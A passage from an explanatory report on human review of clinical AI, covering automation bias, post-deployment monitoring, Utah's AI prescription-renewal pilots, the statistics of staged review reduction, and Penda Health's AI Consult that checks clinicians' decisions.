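Suppose the pharmacists choose a safe dose for 45 of the 60 patients (75%) without a suggestion and for 33 (55%) with a wrong one. The wrong suggestions have lowered their performance by about 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3 to 37. The pharmacists also get a quarter of the cases wrong without the AI, and changing how the screen presents the AI's dose would not fix those errors.

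Disagreements that arise in live use are an easier source of information. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a September 2026 paper from a British NHS trust, drew partly on a study of cases where clinicians and a fracture-detection AI disagreed, and turned the lessons into a checklist for introducing other AI systems. Software can collect these disagreements automatically, and an expert can then decide who was right. But this method misses the cases in which the review has failed, where the clinician and the AI agree on a wrong answer.

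### How much monitoring happens after launch

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI found none that described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and early testing. The claim is hard to check because Yesil doesn't name the review or its authors. The headline also overstates the finding, since a hospital may have monitored its system even if the study didn't mention it, especially if the researchers were writing about how they built the model. Twelve published studies are also weak evidence about the thousands of hospitals that never publish anything.

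Better-documented reviews reach similar but milder conclusions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, published in July 2026, concludes that direct evidence on monitoring AI in live use is limited. The strongest evidence came from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and with an emphasis on radiology. Regulatory approval doesn't supply the missing evidence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials.

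Even hospitals that monitor AI may not measure how accurate it is. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) discusses two evaluations of software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients. One followed 20 clinicians through 8,527 visits and measured documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. The other, a randomized trial with 238 doctors, also concentrated on efficiency and had no systematic method for characterizing the inaccuracies observed.

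The same paper describes a counterexample to Yesil's finding. Its research team ran an AI agent inside a hospital's electronic record system and combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback during use, technical monitoring and cost tracking. The researchers believe they were the first to demonstrate all of this in a single continuous system. Their work shows that a hospital can keep clinicians involved after launch, but clinicians' comments don't measure what share of errors they catch, because they can't comment on errors they didn't notice.

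Monitoring also has to lead to changes. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 conversations between patients and an AI coach, warns that occasional checks by clinicians are likely to miss important failures, while reading every message would exhaust them. It advises professionals to look for signs that reviewers' findings change the system, such as new decision thresholds or growing agreement between automated and human evaluations. Growing agreement is a sound sign only if the human evaluators can't see the automated grade, because otherwise they may be learning to copy it.

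Nobody has settled which results should make a hospital act. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of earlier reviews, lists this as an open question and calls for researchers to measure over-reliance and alert fatigue alongside a model's accuracy. Until there is a standard, each hospital has to set its own limits before it sees the results, because afterward people may have a reason to explain away a bad one.

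### Warning signs and how to confirm them

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation, so a manager should run the test before changing anything or blaming anyone.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Several days without a rejection | The model has improved | Plant seeded errors of every type |
| Approvals faster than anyone could read the text | The pharmacist had already studied the patient's record | Plant errors among the orders she approves fastest |
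| Fewer rejections after a model update | The new model makes fewer dangerous suggestions | Repeat the seeded-error test and blindly re-review approved orders |
| Much higher agreement when the AI's dose comes first | The AI is correcting her mistakes | Show wrong doses for some seeded cases and no dose for others |
| A catch rate above 90% on old seeds | The reviewers have become more skilled | Randomly mix old seeds with new ones of similar difficulty |
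| Harm from an approved order | The decisive result arrived after the approval | Have a second pharmacist judge a copy of the original screen |

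## When to reduce, remove or reverse human review

If repeated tests show that an AI rarely makes a dangerous suggestion, a hospital may reasonably ask whether a person still needs to approve every suggestion. It could review fewer of them, stop reviewing them, or reverse the roles so that the person decides and the AI checks. Utah plans to end routine review for many prescription renewals, and enough information is public to judge both the plan and its early results.

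### Utah's plan for renewals without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah allowed the health technology company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with an AI chatbot under a regulatory sandbox, which waives certain laws so that companies can test new technology. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses from about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma, answers some questions and pays $4. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

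Doctronic reduces human review of its AI's prescription renewals in stages, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article by a physician. For each group of drugs, doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescription reaches a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the AI handles requests alone and involves a clinician only when its own rules require it. From the 251st request, a patient may therefore be taking the drug before any doctor looks at the renewal.

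The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and asked for its immediate suspension in a letter of April 20. The 11 members who signed argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They warned that without this reassessment, patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

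KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused to halt the pilot. The state wrote in a letter that the pilot was operating safely at the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every refill decision. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) added that it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. The first argument holds only while doctors review every decision, and the pilot is designed to end that universal review.

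The state makes a better argument when it compares the AI with ordinary renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the sandbox, points out in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that busy clinics often process refill requests in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little attention to recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. About 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and some may go without their drugs if the AI doesn't renew them. If the AI replaces a hasty approval or no treatment at all, patients may lose little when the doctor's review ends.

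However, the office acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals. It also concedes that recent information matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers. Easier renewals can help only some of the people who stop taking their drugs. Others stop because of cost, side effects or a complicated regimen, according to a New England Journal of Medicine paper summarized in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

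### What the AI can't see

Doctronic's AI bases renewals on a dispensing record, which lists the drugs a patient has collected from pharmacies. The record doesn't reliably show laboratory results, hospital stays or a doctor's note that a drug should stop. Suppose the man with the blood clot goes home and asks the AI to renew his anticoagulant. The record would show that he had collected his drug on time, but not that his kidney function had fallen from 78 to 24.

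In its memo, the state office considered requiring access to a patient's health record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share the record or have a free video appointment. Patients could decline both. The office reasoned that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record would matter most.

That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memo, which proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. It also proposes requiring current laboratory values before the AI renews the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. The list therefore evidently still included drugs for which recent results matter. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state later dropped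 two drugs.

The AI's ability to refer difficult cases to a doctor doesn't solve this problem because, as researchers wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine (quoted in Nonalgorithmic), "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

### What the pilot has found so far

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

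For every 1,000 cases, these percentages give:

| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 wanted more information | 720 |
| AI referred the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 thought this was too cautious | 280 |

The doctors judged that 258 cases (193 + 65) needed more than a simple renewal. The AI referred 193 of them, or 75%. Without review, the other 65 would have gone to the pharmacy. We can't tell how many of those would have hurt anyone, since a test result that a doctor asks for may turn out to be normal. But the 91% agreement rate makes the system sound safer than the share of cases needing a doctor that it referred, which was three-quarters.

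Even the 91% may be too favorable. The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is weak evidence that this information left out no problems.

Later data show that the pilot has been small. Nonalgorithmic, citing an October report by KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, says the pilot received 2,317 refill requests from January through September and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the state's figures. The two percentages may measure different things, since some patients may have given up or asked for an ineligible drug before the AI made any recommendation.

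Fewer than 600 renewals had been completed, so at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250 completed renewals each. If every request counts towards the 250, as many as nine groups could have reached it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Nonalgorithmic's November article doesn't say whether any group had moved beyond review of every order.

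Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The state has begun reviewing the company's results with 10 volunteer clinicians. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on them. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, more than 2% of completed renewals raised safety concerns. These concerns don't mean that patients were injured, but a lack of reported injuries doesn't show that the renewals were safe, because a patient who has a bleed two months later may never tell the company.

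Evidence that the pilot helps patients is also thin. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. In June, the office told Reason that it was exploring the use of outside auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026).

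### What 250 clean cases can establish

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals in one group of drugs and find no harmful errors. The true rate of harmful errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, the upper 95% confidence limit. A set of 250 renewals would contain no harmful errors about 5% of the time at that rate, and 29% of the time at a rate of 0.5%.

The invented pharmacy handles 250 suggestions in half a day, so a rate of 1.2% would mean 6 dangerous suggestions a day. A clean run of 250 therefore couldn't rule out even the pharmacy's assumed rate of 5 a day.

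The 1.2% also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed every harmful error. If they catch only some, the limit rises:

**highest plausible rate of harmful errors ≈ 3 ÷ (number of cases with no error found × catch rate)**

| Cases with no error found | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% | 1.2% |
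| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The middle row covers both of Doctronic's review stages. If the doctors catch only one error in five, the upper limit on the true error rate after 1,250 clean cases is the same as it would be after 250 clean cases with perfect reviewers.

Pooling results for a group of drugs can also hide one with a higher error rate than the others. Doctronic counts its 250 decisions separately for each drug class (Medical Economics, 2026). If a class contains ten equally popular drugs, each accounts for only 25 cases, and the harmful error rate for any one drug could be as high as 11%.

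High agreement doesn't make up for these small numbers. The state invited the medical board to judge the AI partly by how often doctors agreed with it, but the experiments described earlier show that clinicians often accept wrong advice once they have seen it. For an independent check, Utah could give a sample of requests to doctors who can see each patient's full health record but not the AI's recommendation. The important figure would be how often the AI would renew a drug that these doctors would not. Utah could then plant harmful renewals among the regular reviewers' cases to measure how many they miss.

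### Reducing review without losing sight of errors

Utah's newer acne pilot keeps some review permanently. HealthDay reports that Nolla Health began offering AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October 2026. The AI bases them on a scan of the patient's face and her medical history. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and checks those for the next 400 every week. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

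Even if reviewers find no harmful errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of harmful errors could still be about 3%. That is easier to accept here because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, but the same review schedule would be reckless for anticoagulants.

A random 10% sample can expose a repeated error, though slowly. It has a 52% chance of including at least one of 7 bad prescriptions and a 90% chance of including at least one of 22. The doctor would still have to recognize the error. Doctronic's final stage has no routine sample, so the state would have to rely on complaints, special audits and the AI's own referrals.

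In another Utah pilot, the company August AI would refill medicines for long-term conditions, and it needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Requiring this approval is safer than ending review automatically after a set number of cases, provided that the regulators ask how many errors the reviewers could have caught.

The invented pharmacy could reduce review one drug at a time. Suppose it would stop routine review of a laxative once it showed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 suggestions are dangerous. If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous errors, they would need to check 3,750 suggestions in a row without finding one. At 20 laxative suggestions a day, that would take about six months. The same standard would be too loose for an anticoagulant. At 50 orders a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would send a dangerous anticoagulant dose to a ward every 20 days on average.

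An AI system's past performance may not predict how it will perform after it changes. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may change an AI tool significantly after a health system has adopted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. A pharmacy that has stopped reviewing laxative suggestions should therefore resume full review after a major model update, a change in the data the model receives, or a serious error, until new tests justify stopping again. To resume review at short notice, it needs pharmacists with time in their schedules and recent practice in working out doses.

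### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

A reviewer can also introduce errors. In an August 2026 essay in JAMA, Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors argue that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors in some areas, and that doctors who check its work are likely to make it worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their case. Two coauthors have business interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

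Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments with people and AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people did better than the AI, but when the AI did better, adding a person made performance significantly worse than the AI's alone.

Emanuel and his coauthors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if a team only matches the AI, the doctors haven't lowered its performance.

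Two studies described earlier also suggest that human review can make AI answers worse. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it, and doctors' edits to g-AMIE's notes made the diagnosis worse more often than better. Emanuel and his coauthors offer algorithm aversion and loss of skill as explanations. A reviewer who distrusts the AI, or no longer knows the task well, is more likely to replace a good answer with a worse one.

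They also cite a 2023 randomized trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. These patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The result is impressive for a narrow task, but the trial compared the AI with standard care, not with an AI whose every dose a clinician reviewed, so it can't show whether such a review would have helped or hurt. They acknowledge that most of their other evidence comes from simulated cases.

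### Doctors who improved with AI advice

A November 2026 study by Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, is more favorable to doctors working with AI. Nine board-certified primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients, with one doctor per patient. After submitting each plan, the doctor saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 3 Flash and could revise the plan.

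The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The improvement was largest in specialist cases, where the share doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. Grades improved for 51 plans and worsened for 6. Harmful changes were uncommon. Doctors added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4% of cases, dropped a necessary test in 3.5%, and dropped a necessary treatment, referral or follow-up in 0.5%.

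This is good evidence that the advice helped the doctors write more complete plans, but not that the doctors improved on the AI. On a larger set of 3,200 similar cases, even the weakest of seven Gemini models followed guidelines 71.6% of the time without help from a doctor or outside sources. Gemini 3 Flash alone would therefore probably have scored higher than the doctors it advised.

However, the scoring may favor the AI, because a plan lost marks for leaving something out but not for listing every test in the textbook. A doctor who omits an expensive test that is unlikely to change the treatment may score lower while serving the patient better.

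An AI grader also marked the plans, and it came from the same model family as the AI that gave the advice. No group of doctors revised their plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. The Google researchers who ran the study acknowledge both limits.

### Why average accuracy doesn't settle the question

Bergamaschi and colleagues counted unsafe doses, contraindicated treatments and missed life-threatening warning signs as major deviations. The share of plans with a major deviation fell from 2% to 1%, or from four plans to two, after the doctors saw the AI's advice. These are far too few cases to show that assistance prevents dangerous errors.

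The study was even less able to show whether doctors catch the AI's dangerous errors, because physicians who graded AI plans for the same 200 cases found only one major deviation. The doctors' average score would have been almost the same whether they were very good or very bad at catching dangerous advice.

A reviewer can lower average accuracy and still protect patients. On a typical day in the invented pharmacy, 5 of the 500 suggestions are dangerous. The pharmacist corrects 4 of them but wrongly changes 1% of the sound doses, or about 5. That leaves 6 wrong orders instead of 5, so accuracy falls from 99% to 98.8%, and the AI would appear to do better without her in a study that counted every error equally. But if the 4 errors she corrected would have caused serious bleeding, and the 5 she introduced are slightly low doses of a laxative, patients are much safer with her there.

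More generally, review reduces harm if:

**dangerous suggestions corrected × harm from each > sound suggestions spoiled × harm from each**

If the pharmacist corrects 4 dangerous suggestions a day and spoils 5 good ones, review is worthwhile if a dangerous suggestion does more than 1.25 times as much harm as one of her mistakes. If a better model makes only one dangerous suggestion every two days, then at the same rates she corrects 0.4 a day and still spoils about 5, so a dangerous suggestion has to be more than 12 times as harmful. An anticoagulant overdose is easily that much worse than a mistake with a laxative, but it may not be that much worse than her mistakes if she also spoils anticoagulant doses.

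Emanuel and his coauthors' argument therefore has merit, and it will grow stronger as models improve. But before removing reviewers, a hospital can try to stop them from making good suggestions worse. It could let the pharmacist hold an order on her own authority but require any new dose to pass the same automatic checks as the AI's. A wrong objection would then usually cause a delay instead of a wrong dose.

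### When the AI checks the person

In the reverse arrangement, a clinician makes the decision and the AI looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult this way. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training followed by a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool in 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics.

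AI Consult runs in the background of the electronic record. When a clinician finishes an important section, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns one of three results:

- Green means it found no concern, and the clinician sees only a check mark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose whether to read.
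- Red means a serious concern, which appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician makes the final decision in every case. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

In Penda's earlier version, which worked less well, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. Penda also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In a hospital too, a doctor will probably correct a dose more readily while writing the order than after telling the patient and nurse about it.

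About half the clinicians had AI Consult during the study. Independent physicians rated records from both groups. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

Those figures imply that roughly 35% of visits without AI Consult had a diagnostic error and 55% had a treatment error. With it, the rates were about 29% and 48%, so most of the errors remained. The raters counted problems such as poor patient education and missing follow-up plans as errors, so these percentages are not rates of dangerous prescribing.

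Patients in the AI group didn't clearly recover more often. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, a later randomized trial of essentially the same system by Agweyu and colleagues (2026) also found better records and treatment plans but no statistically significant reduction in treatment failure after 14 days. Many patients in primary care recover despite a flawed plan, which makes a benefit hard to detect. Some of the improvement may also have been in how clinicians wrote up visits.

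Penda's records are open to the same two interpretations. The share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians learned to avoid the mistakes, but some may have learned what to write to avoid the alert. Patient safety reports contained no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm, though such reports include only what someone noticed. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

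### Reversing the roles in the pharmacy

Under this arrangement, the doctor on the surgical ward would choose the anticoagulant dose herself. If she entered the full dose, the software could immediately show a red alert with the kidney result of 24, and she could reduce the dose before a pharmacist saw the order.

The main advantage of having the AI check orders instead of drafting them is that its failures are less likely to introduce new errors. An AI that drafts orders can suggest a dangerous dose that the doctor would never have chosen. If it only checks the doctor's orders, it can miss a mistake or raise a false alarm, but a new error reaches the patient only if the doctor accepts bad advice from an alert. This protection weakens if doctors start relying on the alerts, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' study seem to have done.

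The arrangement also needs strict limits on alerts. If 35% of the pharmacy's 500 daily orders triggered a red alert, doctors would face 175 pop-ups a day and would probably start dismissing them. Penda had to relax its threshold for incomplete patient histories after early versions raised too many alerts. Fixed rules can handle some checks without an LLM. Before AI Consult, Penda used simple decision trees for some common conditions, which, together with other quality improvements, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

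Reversing the roles, so that doctors write the orders and the software checks them, gives up most of the time that AI drafting saves. A hospital could do this for only some drugs. For example, the AI could draft laxative orders while doctors write anticoagulant orders. The software would then compare each anticoagulant dose with the patient's latest kidney result before the order reaches the pharmacist.
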